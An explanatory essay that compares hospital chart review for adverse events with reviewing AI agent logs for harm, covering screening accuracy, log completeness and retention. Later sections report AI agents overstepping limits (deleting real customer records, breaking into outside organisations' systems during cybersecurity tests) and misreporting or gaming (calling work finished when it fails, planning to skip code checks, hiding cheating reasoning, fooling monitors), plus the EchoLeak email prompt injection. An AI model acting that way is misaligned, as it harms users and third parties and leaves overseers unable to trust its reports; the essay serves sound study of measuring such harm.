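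The critique accepts that a large review of records is a reasonable way to make a conservative estimate of how often substandard care injures patients. It mainly objects to using the same judgements to decide whether particular malpractice claims were valid. A few wrong judgements that would hardly change a rate based on 30,000 records matter a great deal among 47 claims.

Brennan and colleagues defended the rate by noting that their two teams had found similar numbers of adverse events, 48 and 56. They also argued that random errors blur differences between groups of patients, so the differences they found were more likely to be real. The second argument is sound as long as reviewers make the same mistakes in every group. The similar totals are weaker evidence, because the same investigators trained both teams and gave them the same form, so the teams could easily have shared a bias.

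Harvard's count of 1,278 injuries may not have been conservative, either. Suppose a team recognises 80 percent of the injuries in the charts it reads. If it also wrongly finds an injury in 2 percent of the other charts, then the 7,743 charts that physicians read contained about 1,440 injuries, and Harvard's count was too low. If the error rate is 5 percent, the charts contained about 1,190 injuries, and the count was too high. Agreement between reviewers can't show which is true, because the two teams' results fit both assumptions about equally well. The teams agreed on 35 injuries and disagreed on 34 records. They would be expected to agree on about 38 and disagree on about 29 under the first assumption, and to agree on about 32 and disagree on about 41 under the second.

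### The Global Trigger Tool

Having experts read thousands of charts is also expensive. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American patient-safety organisation, developed a quicker form of chart review called the Global Trigger Tool. Hospitals use it to track their own harm rates over time, often by reviewing as few as 20 records a month.

Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, independently look through each chart for about 54 triggers. These are mostly narrower than Harvard's criteria and include abnormal laboratory results, an order to stop a drug, and the use of an antidote. When reviewers find a trigger, they read only the relevant part of the chart to see whether harm occurred, and they spend at most 20 minutes on each chart. The two then agree on their findings, and a physician answers questions and approves the result, generally without reviewing the chart.

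The tool also uses a broader definition of an adverse event. It counts any unintended physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to, if the patient needed extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or died. The injury doesn't have to prolong the stay or leave a disability. If Mrs Doyle had developed a mild rash from an antibiotic and needed a cream for it, the Global Trigger Tool would have counted the rash but the Harvard study would not. The tool's definition is narrower in one respect, because it leaves out harm from failing to act.

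Classen and colleagues tested the Global Trigger Tool on 795 adult admissions from October 2004 at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. At least one adverse event occurred in 33.2 percent of the admissions. Reviewers using the tool found 354 events, while the hospitals' own reporting systems found 4. All the investigators had ties to the institute that developed the tool, which also paid for part of the study.

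At one of the hospitals, a separate team examined everything available about the same patients, including their other health records and billing data. The tool identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had an adverse event according to that review, and it wrongly flagged nobody. But the separate team also relied on what staff had written down, so the comparison could not show how often the tool missed harm that nobody recorded.

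Of the 354 events, 204 were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed some treatment. Without them, the count falls from 45 to 19 events per 100 admissions. That is still far above the Harvard study's 3.7 percent of stays, but these hospitals were large referral centres with seriously ill patients, and harm counted even if care had only contributed to it.

In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), Bates and colleagues used triggers in a more varied group of 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Nurses reviewed 2,809 admissions from 2018, and physicians then judged the possible adverse events. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions. NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the study defines an adverse event in the same way as the Global Trigger Tool. Just under a third of the 978 events were serious, meaning they required substantial intervention or a long recovery,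 or worse.

The Massachusetts study reported seven deaths, or 0.25 percent of admissions, while the Harvard study linked deaths to adverse events in about 0.5 percent of admissions in 1984. Seven is a small number, and patients and treatments had changed in 34 years, but deaths should have risen if American hospitals had become six times as dangerous. As in the comparison between Australia and the United States, the extra injuries were mostly the less severe ones.

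The Swedish study helps to separate the effect of the review tool from the effect of how harm is defined. One team used the Harvard criteria and the other used the Global Trigger Tool, but both counted harm even if it hadn't prolonged the stay or left a disability. The Harvard team found adverse events in 28.6 percent of admissions and the Global Trigger Tool team in 24.3 percent. After each team had considered the other's findings, the figures rose to 29.7 and 28.0 percent. Orthopaedic patients are harmed by their care more often than most, so these rates don't apply to hospitals generally, but they show that reviewers using the Harvard criteria can find rates far above 3 or 4 percent.

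The study can't establish that the Harvard method is better. The nurse who used it knew orthopaedics and the hospital's computer system well, while the nurse who used the Global Trigger Tool had to learn the system for the study. Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily be due to the reviewers.

Reviewers who use the Global Trigger Tool agree about as well as Harvard's teams did. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that found a mean kappa of 0.65.

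### Language models as screeners

In *Retrospective case record review*, Neale and Woloshynowych called the method cumbersome and costly and asked for more efficient screening. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read charts cheaply, and researchers have begun to compare them with human reviewers.

Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, used language models to look for blood clots in the lung caused by hospital care in Calgary. Nurses had already reviewed 10,066 charts and found 40 cases. Software split each patient's notes into short passages and picked out the relevant ones, for example by searching for words such as "thrombosis". A model then read these passages, in some versions with details from the discharge summary, and answered yes or no. The best of the four models found 35 of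 the 40 cases.

Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, used a model to look for infections after 5,299 operations at Stanford. The model flagged all 146 infections that the hospital's specialists had identified. It also flagged 1,576 patients whom the specialists judged to have no infection. It often mistook harmless fluid under a wound for an infection, or counted an infection that had been the reason for the operation.

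In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a model checked the records of 277 British patients for prescribing problems rather than injuries. A clinician found that 206 of the patients had a problem that needed action.

| | Calgary | Stanford | NHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the problem | 0.4% | 2.8% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
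| Specificity | 98.4% | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 17% | 8% | 94% |

Most of the Calgary model's alarms were false and nearly all of the NHS model's were right, even though the Calgary model was much better at clearing unaffected patients. This happened because the Calgary model was used to detect a rarer problem. Counting its alarms would have put the rate of these clots at about 2 percent, five times too high. Counting the Stanford alarms would have given an infection rate of 32 percent instead of 2.8 percent.

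False alarms matter much less if people check them. The Stanford model reduced the number of patients needing human review from 5,299 to 1,722, about the same saving as Harvard's analysts achieved. This reduction may overstate the benefit, because the hospital already had software that picked out likely infections. Its specialists had used that software to choose which charts to read, so the model's perfect sensitivity was measured only against the infections they knew about.

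The NHS model flagged all 206 patients who needed action, but it fully identified what was wrong in only 121 of them. That may be good enough for screening that a physician will check, but not for deciding what caused an injury.

The Calgary and Stanford teams used models that were small or dated by late 2026, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may well raise fewer false alarms. The low cost of having models read records would also make it practical to examine those that match no screening criterion.

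Models can also assist human reviewers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), reviewers searched clinical notes for skin reactions to treatments that act on the immune system. With a model's help, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.50 to 0.82 and they took about half as long. They may have agreed more partly because they saw the same suggestions, which would raise kappa even if the suggestions were wrong. But they also became more accurate. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of findings that are correct, rose from 0.77 to 0.88.

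## What an AI agent's log records and leaves out

A hospital chart contains what staff noticed and thought worth writing down, often some time after the event. An agent's log is written by software while the agent works, and can include every command and the exact reply. A log can therefore contain a mistake that nobody noticed, which makes it better evidence than a chart in some ways. But it covers only what passes between the agent, its user and its tools, and the damage often happens somewhere else.

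### A log excerpt, line by line

Suppose Dana runs a firm that supplies restaurants, and her agent has access to the firm's customer database. An invented excerpt from one run might look like this:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Instruction | Dana asks the agent to clear the old test accounts out of the customer database |
| 14:02:31 | Reasoning | Test accounts have no orders, so select accounts with no orders in the past 12 months |
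| 14:02:40 | Tool call | Database tool, delete |
| 14:02:40 | Arguments | Table: customers. Condition: no order in the past 12 months |
| 14:02:41 | Result | Success, 412 rows |
| 14:02:55 | Message to user | The agent reports that it has removed 412 test accounts |

Reviewers can compare the agent's actions with the instruction, but the instruction doesn't show which accounts Dana had in mind or whether the firm had a standing rule against deleting customer data.

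The reasoning suggests that the error arose when the agent went from accounts that had never ordered anything to accounts that hadn't ordered for a year. The second group could include real restaurants that had closed for a refit or gone to a competitor for a while.

Reviewers can tell from the tool call that the agent made the deletion, not Dana or a colleague. The call's arguments show the exact condition the agent used to select accounts. If the firm has a backup, someone could apply the same condition to it and list all 412.

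The result shows that the deletion worked. If the database had refused the command, the log would contain the same mistake, but the firm would have lost nothing. Dana might not notice the problem for weeks, partly because the agent's final message called the accounts test accounts when the agent hadn't checked them.

These lines from Dana's log leave little doubt about what the agent did, but reviewers still can't tell from them whether there was a harm event. They don't know how many of the 412 were real customers, whether a backup exists, or whether the firm lost any business. Harvard's physicians usually had the opposite difficulty. Mrs Doyle's chart, for example, made her abscess plain but not its cause.

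### Why test scores are not enough

Developers usually judge agents by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Most benchmarks report only whether the agent succeeded. A benchmark that checked whether the test accounts were gone would count Dana's run as a success.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores can't support claims about safe deployment. In one of its examples, two coding agents fail a task and get the same score, although one made a small syntax error and the other deleted an entire branch of the code repository. An agent can also break a rule on the way to the right answer and still be scored as successful.

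One test of the argument used a benchmark in which agents act as an airline's customer-service staff and another model plays the customer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score. But when the simulated customers pushed for exceptions, GPT-4 Turbo broke the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example by granting a refund. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the ratio is rough. Reading the logs also revealed faults in half of the benchmark's 50 tasks, and excluding those tasks nearly doubled the average score.

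Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks aren't enough, because testers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. In Dana's case, a test that compared the database before and after the run would catch the missing customers without anyone reading a log, but somebody would first have to think of checking for them. The log contains the deletion whether or not anyone expected it.

Another objection is that logs are often too long for people to read, so AI models have to read them, and those models also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but an easier task doesn't make the models accurate enough to count rare events. Most of the Calgary model's alarms were false because the blood clots it looked for were so rare. Kirgis and colleagues want people to check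 a sample of the models' labels.

Log analysis may be necessary for measuring harm, but it isn't sufficient. Benchmark logs can show that an agent will delete a branch, but they can't measure the resulting harm, because no real customer loses anything in a test.

### Action coverage and record fidelity

The excerpt from Dana's run is unusually complete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database and leaves a log entry. The entry shows that the agent made the call, but not what it asked for or what data came back, so a reviewer could not reconstruct what happened.

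They use two measures to separate these problems. Both cover the actions that matter for an audit, such as file operations, database queries, outside requests and approvals.

action coverage = relevant actions that appear in the log / relevant actions the agent took

record fidelity = average, over the actions that appear, of (needed details that survive / details needed)

Suppose Dana's agent took five relevant actions and four of them appear in the log. Action coverage is then 80 percent. Suppose also that a reviewer needs the tool, arguments, result and time to reconstruct an action. Three of the recorded actions have all four details, but the deletion has only the tool and the time. Record fidelity is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or about 88 percent.

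Those figures are fairly high, even though nobody can reconstruct from the log the one action that did damage. They can be even higher for longer runs. If the agent had also read 1,000 files and the log had recorded every read in full, fidelity would be above 99.9 percent. Anyone using these measures to judge whether logs are good enough for counting harm should calculate them separately for actions that can do damage.

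Measuring action coverage also requires knowing what the agent did, including anything missing from the log. Reviewers would need a second source for that, such as the database's own record of changes. Harvard's supervisors had no second source when they rechecked the screening with the same form.

Neither measure covers harm from failing to act. If an agent monitoring a server ignores a warning, its log may contain the warning and then nothing unusual. Reviewers have to notice the missing response, as physicians reviewing a chart have to notice that a scan was late.

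A missing detail can also make a whole class of questions unanswerable. If a log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check whether the agent got permission before deleting something, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on whether an agent followed a rule: it complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't show which. People reviewing logs for harm need the third option too. Without it, they will probably record many unclear runs as harmless and underestimate the harm rate.

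Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on a tool, built by members of their team, that intercepts each action before it happens and records the arguments, result, time and decision. The tool added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

### The circumstances of an action

Even a fully recorded action can be hard to judge without the steps around it. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but it doesn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent had reworded it and tried again, or that a person had approved the second attempt. A reviewer can't tell whether the agent bypassed a safeguard or corrected a mistake and followed the proper procedure.

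When a log contains no approval, reviewers don't know whether nobody approved the action or the software failed to record the approval. Mrs Doyle's physicians faced the same uncertainty about her antibiotics. Software could reduce this uncertainty by recording the start and end of every stage, so that reviewers could see where records are missing.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. If one agent gives a task to a second, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data, the log may show only the second agent's request. Each company may hold a different part of the record, and the details often disappear when someone copies an agent's output into an email or report.

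Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover part of this. The software hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it, which can help show which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, the signal gave the correct author for 82 to 87 percent of the text. The method can't recover arguments that nobody recorded.

### What an incident file needs besides the log

Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need to find out why an agent caused harm. The first item is a complete activity log, which should include the developer's standing instructions to the model, any web pages or documents it read, and records from the scaffolding, the code that passes information between the model and its tools.

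Investigators also need documents that identify the exact version of the model and describe recent changes to it, its training and its scaffolding. With the same version, settings and environment, they may be able to run the task again. Physicians reviewing a chart can only imagine what would have happened if the surgeon had given antibiotics, but someone investigating Dana's case could restore a copy of the database, reword the instruction and see whether the agent still deletes real customers' records. The agent may behave differently on each attempt, so a single repeat would provide little evidence.

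The third part of the file describes the tools, including what the agent had permission to do and each tool's state before and after the run. If an agent shops online, for example, investigators may need to know what was already in the basket. The log leaves out some of this information. A browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots, which wouldn't show that the user had agreed to a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session.

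They apply the list to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Outsiders can't tell from the public information whether Copilot wrongly classified the hidden instructions as a legitimate request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

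A study of harm rates wouldn't need all of this for every run. Ezell and colleagues want to find causes so that developers can prevent future incidents, while a reviewer counting harm events mainly has to decide whether each run led to one. In Dana's case, the reviewer would still need the firm's backup and a conversation with Dana.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

The reasoning in a log can sometimes show whether an agent's intent was good or bad. According to Ezell and colleagues, one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat on a test by skipping the checks on its code. But they also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. Training can make this worse. When developers penalised models for writing about cheating, some models stopped writing about it but continued to cheat.

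An explicit plan to do something harmful is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. If Dana's agent had written that it was deleting real customers to save space, reviewers would have good reason to look further. The innocent explanation it gave doesn't rule out another cause. Reviewers can often classify the harm without settling why the agent acted, because the definition of a harm event doesn't depend on intent.

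### Harm that appears later or elsewhere

In Nian and colleagues' email example, the recipient complains the next day that the message disclosed private information. The run ended when the agent sent the email, so the log shows a task that went smoothly. Dana's log would look just as uneventful if a restaurant found three weeks later that it could no longer place orders.

Hospitals have the same difficulty, but their patients often come back, as Mrs Doyle did. Dana might likewise open a new session to ask the agent why a customer can't log in. Reviewers could connect the two runs if the logs used the same identifier for her firm. If she rang a technician instead, there would be no second run to connect.

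Harm to third parties is even harder to find. The person whose private details went out in the email may never have used the agent and may not know that one was involved. No log is kept for that person the way a chart is kept for a patient. A review based only on logs will therefore tend to miss both delayed harm and harm to third parties. To find these, reviewers will need complaints, follow-up questions or records from the systems the agent changed.

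### Protecting logs from alteration

Reviewers also need to know that nobody has changed the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. The first is no protection, which lets anyone with access alter an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry carries a code that depends on the entry before it, so a later change breaks the chain. Digital signatures let outsiders check the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

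Only two of the existing approaches surveyed had records that could reveal tampering. Signing an old log can't show that nobody altered it before it was signed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found falsified entries in some agent logs. When a lot depends on one entry, reviewers should compare it with a record that the agent couldn't write to.

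### Privacy and short retention

The details that make a log useful are often private. Dana's log might contain her customers' names, addresses and debts, and a log from a medical or legal office could be far more sensitive. Under European data-protection law, organisations should keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with recording every argument and result in full. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request, and Kirgis and colleagues also favour controlled access for independent researchers. But if someone redacts the account names in Dana's log, reviewers can no longer see that one of the "test accounts" was a well-known restaurant. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy methods would keep enough detail for an audit.

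Developers also delete many logs quickly. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have no data retained. By contrast, the Harvard screeners could find almost all of the records they sought years after the patients had left the hospital.

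Keeping suspicious logs longer helps investigators but can badly distort a rate estimated from the stored logs. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs a month and the developer flags 100 of them, or 0.1 percent. The developer deletes the other logs after a month and keeps the flagged ones for a year. At the end of the year it holds about 101,100 logs, of which 1,200 are flagged. In a random sample of these, about 1.2 percent would be flagged, twelve times the true share. Reviewers could avoid this by sampling only from the latest month, but they would then have little time to learn about delayed harm. They would also miss customers who had opted out of retention, who may use agents for different and more sensitive work.

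### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs. EU legislators postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules already apply.

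Once the duties begin, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after release. For most systems, the article doesn't specify how much detail each entry needs. It doesn't mention arguments, results or reasoning, and it doesn't require protection against tampering. Technical standards may fill in some of these details, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

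Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that companies providing high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Data-protection law can override both. Six months would give delayed harm much more time to surface than 30 days, though less than the Harvard team had.

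Many agents will probably remain outside these rules. The European Commission has explained that agents are not a separate category under the Act, so the rules cover an agent only if it counts as high-risk. That depends on what the agent does, according to the newsletter article *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent that screens job applicants' CVs is high-risk, but one that tidies a restaurant supplier's customer database probably isn't. In that case, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not apply to it, even after 2027.

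## Reviews of agent logs carried out so far

Two large reviews of agent logs in 2026 began with a quick screen followed by a closer judgement, as the Harvard study did. University researchers looked for breakdowns in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own logs for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. AI models did most of the reading in both reviews, which let them cover far more material than a team of physicians could, but neither review gives a usable rate of harm.

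### Breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sessions from 1,639 software projects. They found 14,789 of the sessions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where developers had published their conversations with the agent along with their work. The other 5,785 came from developers who had agreed to public logging. Like the California researchers in the 1970s, the team used the records it could get, which over-represent early adopters and leave out private projects and work inside companies.

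The team looked for what it called misalignment, a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In one session, a developer asked whether a page of images could be split into several pages. The agent instead built a single page that scrolled endlessly, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

The AI model GPT-5.4 screened the sessions. It read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. For every breakdown it found, it wrote a short record with quotations from the log, producing 29,896 candidate episodes.

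The researchers read 100 of these records and found that the model kept making two kinds of mistake. It criticised agents for things the developer hadn't minded, such as starting work without asking first. It also blamed agents for failures that couldn't be confirmed from the log. For example, if a log didn't show an agent editing a file, the model might conclude that the agent hadn't edited it, although the logging tool could have left the edit out.

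The team therefore had GPT-5.4 judge whether the quotations supported each candidate's claim. This second pass kept 16,118 episodes, or 54 percent. More than a third of the rejected candidates (about 4,900) were claims that an agent had failed to do something, when it might have done it outside the log.

### How well the two passes worked

Two experts checked 200 randomly chosen episodes from the final set. Every quotation matched the original log, and the experts judged 93 percent of the episodes genuine (95 percent confidence interval: 89 to 96 percent). At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are false.

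Checking for missed episodes is harder, because someone has to read whole sessions. Two people did this for 30 sessions. They gave a session 2 points if the model had found every valid episode, 1 if its list was only partly complete, and 0 if it had missed the valid episodes. The average was 1.77, or 89 percent of the maximum. This happens to equal the Harvard screeners' sensitivity, but it isn't the share of episodes that the model found. For example, the model's list could have been complete for 23 sessions and partly complete for 7, and the score doesn't show how many episodes were missing from those 7.

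The second pass probably threw away few real episodes. When the researchers gave the model looser instructions, it kept 74 percent of a test set instead of 56 percent. They read 30 of the extra episodes and found that 27 were false.

The team also tested whether the screening would give the same results if repeated. GPT-5.4 had normally read shortened versions of long messages, so the researchers had it reread 30 sessions in full. Of the episodes found in either reading, 82 percent were found in both. The equivalent figure for adverse events was 51 percent in both New York and Australia. The comparison favors GPT-5.4, though, because the same model did both readings with the same instructions and would tend to repeat its mistakes.

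Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 valid episodes in 500 sessions, and GPT-5.4 found 340 in the same sessions. As with the similar totals from Harvard's two teams, these totals don't show how many episodes both models found.

### Judging how serious the episodes were

GPT-5.4 then classified each episode by its consequences.

| Consequence | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost only effort or trust | 90.50% | The agent built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
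| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% | A developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% | The agent changed the settings of a login system and destroyed users' data |
| No damage | 0.08% | |
| Log doesn't show the consequence | 0.91% | |

These shares are much less reliable than the count of episodes. Two researchers independently classified a random sample of 100 episodes and agreed on the severity of 71 percent. They then settled their differences, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answers for only 64 percent. (These are plain percentages. The team didn't report kappa, which corrects for chance, because it can be low even when reviewers usually agree if nearly all cases belong to one category.)

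The 64 percent agreement casts doubt on the 90.5 percent figure. If the sample was typical, the model put about 90 of the 100 episodes in the effort-or-trust category. Even if all 64 matches were in that category, the researchers must have put about 26 of those 90 episodes elsewhere. They may have thought that the agent had done real damage, or that the log didn't show what had happened. The paper doesn't report which, but either would mean that the model put too many episodes in the effort-or-trust category.

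The most serious category is especially uncertain because it contains only 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. If the model wrongly put one in a thousand episodes there, it would produce 16 false cases, more than the whole category. It could also have missed some real cases. Tang and colleagues report that the share of damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2 percent when Claude Opus 4.8 did the classifying, but a share just under 2 percent would still be almost 30 times as high as GPT-5.4's.

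Causes were also hard to identify. The researchers agreed on the cause in 65 percent of the sampled episodes, and the model matched their final answers in 72 percent. In about a quarter of all episodes, the model concluded that the log showed a failure but not its cause.

### Only the breakdowns that developers noticed

The study counted an episode only if the developer objected. If Dana had thanked her agent for removing the test accounts and closed the session, the study would have recorded nothing. It would also have missed cases where a developer noticed a mistake and fixed it without objecting. The people who looked for missed episodes used the same definition, so they would not have counted these cases either.

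Dissatisfaction with care was one of the 18 criteria that sent a hospital record to the physicians. The coding study in effect relied on that criterion alone. A hospital study that did so would miss patients who didn't realise that care had injured them, and would undercount some kinds of harm more than others. Tang and colleagues expect that developers usually speak up when an agent breaks an explicit rule but often repair small coding errors themselves.

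This also makes the trend hard to interpret. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per developer message fell. Agents may have improved, but developers who had come to trust their agents might also have checked less. Over the same period, a growing share of the breakdowns involved agents that misreported their own work, for example by saying that a feature was finished when it didn't run. Such misreporting occurred in 23 percent of breakdowns in the full set. Developers are less likely to object to a failure if the agent has told them that the work succeeded.

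The choice of denominator also affects how agents compare. Agents in a code editor had 0.132 breakdowns per developer message, compared with 0.051 for command-line agents, which developers tend to give larger tasks. The difference is much smaller per session, at roughly 0.85 and 0.68. When command-line agents did damage, it reached systems outside the project in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent for editor agents.

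### Experts disagree about severity in incident reports too

Incident reports, like agent logs, can leave severity unclear. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents using reports in the AI Incident Database. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

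The researchers then gave the same task to eight AI models. Several models' answers on severity matched the reviewers' final joint answers at least as closely as the reviewers' individual answers had matched each other. This standard was easy to meet because the reviewers had agreed so little. The comparison also favoured the models because joint answers usually contain fewer unusual judgements than one person's first opinion.

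The models had more trouble deciding which risk level of the EU's AI Act an incident fell under, and four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five of the pilot's classifications. But they had developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement might not carry over to new ones. With so few incidents, changing one answer can also move a score by ten percentage points.

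When each model classified the same incidents three times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94 percent of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time. Inconsistent answers add noise to any count, although a consistent model can still be wrong every time.

Physicians seem to have found one part of severity easier to judge, since the New York reviewers seldom disagreed about whether a disability had lasted more than six months. That question has a definite answer, and a hospital chart often contains the dates needed to find it. But a coding log usually ends before anyone knows how long the damage lasted.

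### Anthropic's search of its own logs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic started looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

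Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had got into an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A system that relied on victims' reports would have missed at least two of the incidents, and probably all three.

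The first search was incomplete. In August, while gathering logs for an outside investigation by METR, staff found a set of runs that also had internet access but that the July review had not included. One contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant logs because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

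The fourth incident was missed because nobody had included its log in the set to be reviewed, and Anthropic discovered the omission by accident. The Harvard team, by contrast, had listed its records before anyone looked for them, so it knew which ones were missing.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million logs, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from the environments in which it trains its models. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million logs, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed the flagged logs and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious or worse.

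Finding all four incidents is a modest test of the search. A search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed its search. The search would also miss harm that left no sign of internet access. Anthropic reports only that it found nothing as serious, so the number of milder cases is unknown.

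Claude's part in the review raises another doubt about its findings. When Anthropic tested some new automated monitors on the known incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, accepting that model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. An AI reviewer that relies on an agent's own account could make the same mistake in a log that nobody has examined yet.

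### Why the incidents don't give a rate

The rate of incidents per log depends almost entirely on which counts of incidents and logs one uses.

| Counted as harm | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million logs that Claude reviewed | 1 in 2.3 million |
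| 4 incidents | 481 million logs in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

The highest figure is about 5,000 times the lowest, although all four rows describe the same few events. The first two rows also use the July search, which left out the runs with the fourth incident. Part of the difference comes from how incidents are counted, since Anthropic treats four runs that attacked the same company as one incident.

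Most of the difference comes from the denominator. All four incidents happened in tests from one supplier, where the machines were connected to the internet by mistake and the instructions didn't limit where the model could look. Few of the 481 million logs can have come from runs with those conditions. If Anthropic had added another 481 million logs of routine training, the last figure would have fallen by half without any model becoming safer. Similarly, a hospital's surgical death rate would look much lower if it divided surgical deaths by the number of people who entered the hospital instead of the number who had surgery.

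The logs also differ in how much work they cover. The seven runs that led to the incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave a model far more chances to do damage than a short test would. Some of the 481 million logs come from subagents, which carry out part of another agent's task, so one piece of work can produce several logs.

Even with the right denominator, the rate would have a wide margin of error, because finding four incidents would not be surprising if the true average were anywhere from about one to ten. A rate from these tests also wouldn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The search didn't cover tests by other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests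 AI models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

A planned set of runs avoids some of these problems. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs of agents based on nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks, which works out at ten attempts per model at each task. Because AISI knew the number of attempts, it could calculate proper rates, at least for those tasks. One agent refused in 10 percent of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30 percent. But AISI was studying why agents failed rather than what harm they did. It wanted to know whether a low score meant that a model lacked the ability, had refused or had given up.

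### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. The models had misidentified their environment, a mistake Anthropic considered arguably reasonable given their instructions. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped after identifying its target as real.

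By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems. In September it called these problems biased reasoning, meaning that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they had pursued their task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also said that it should have been more careful in July about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It still thought that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet.

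Some of the evidence for bias came from comparing Claude Mythos 5's reasoning during its run with later judgments by fresh copies of the same model. Anthropic showed the copies the tool results from the run one at a time, and they judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions.

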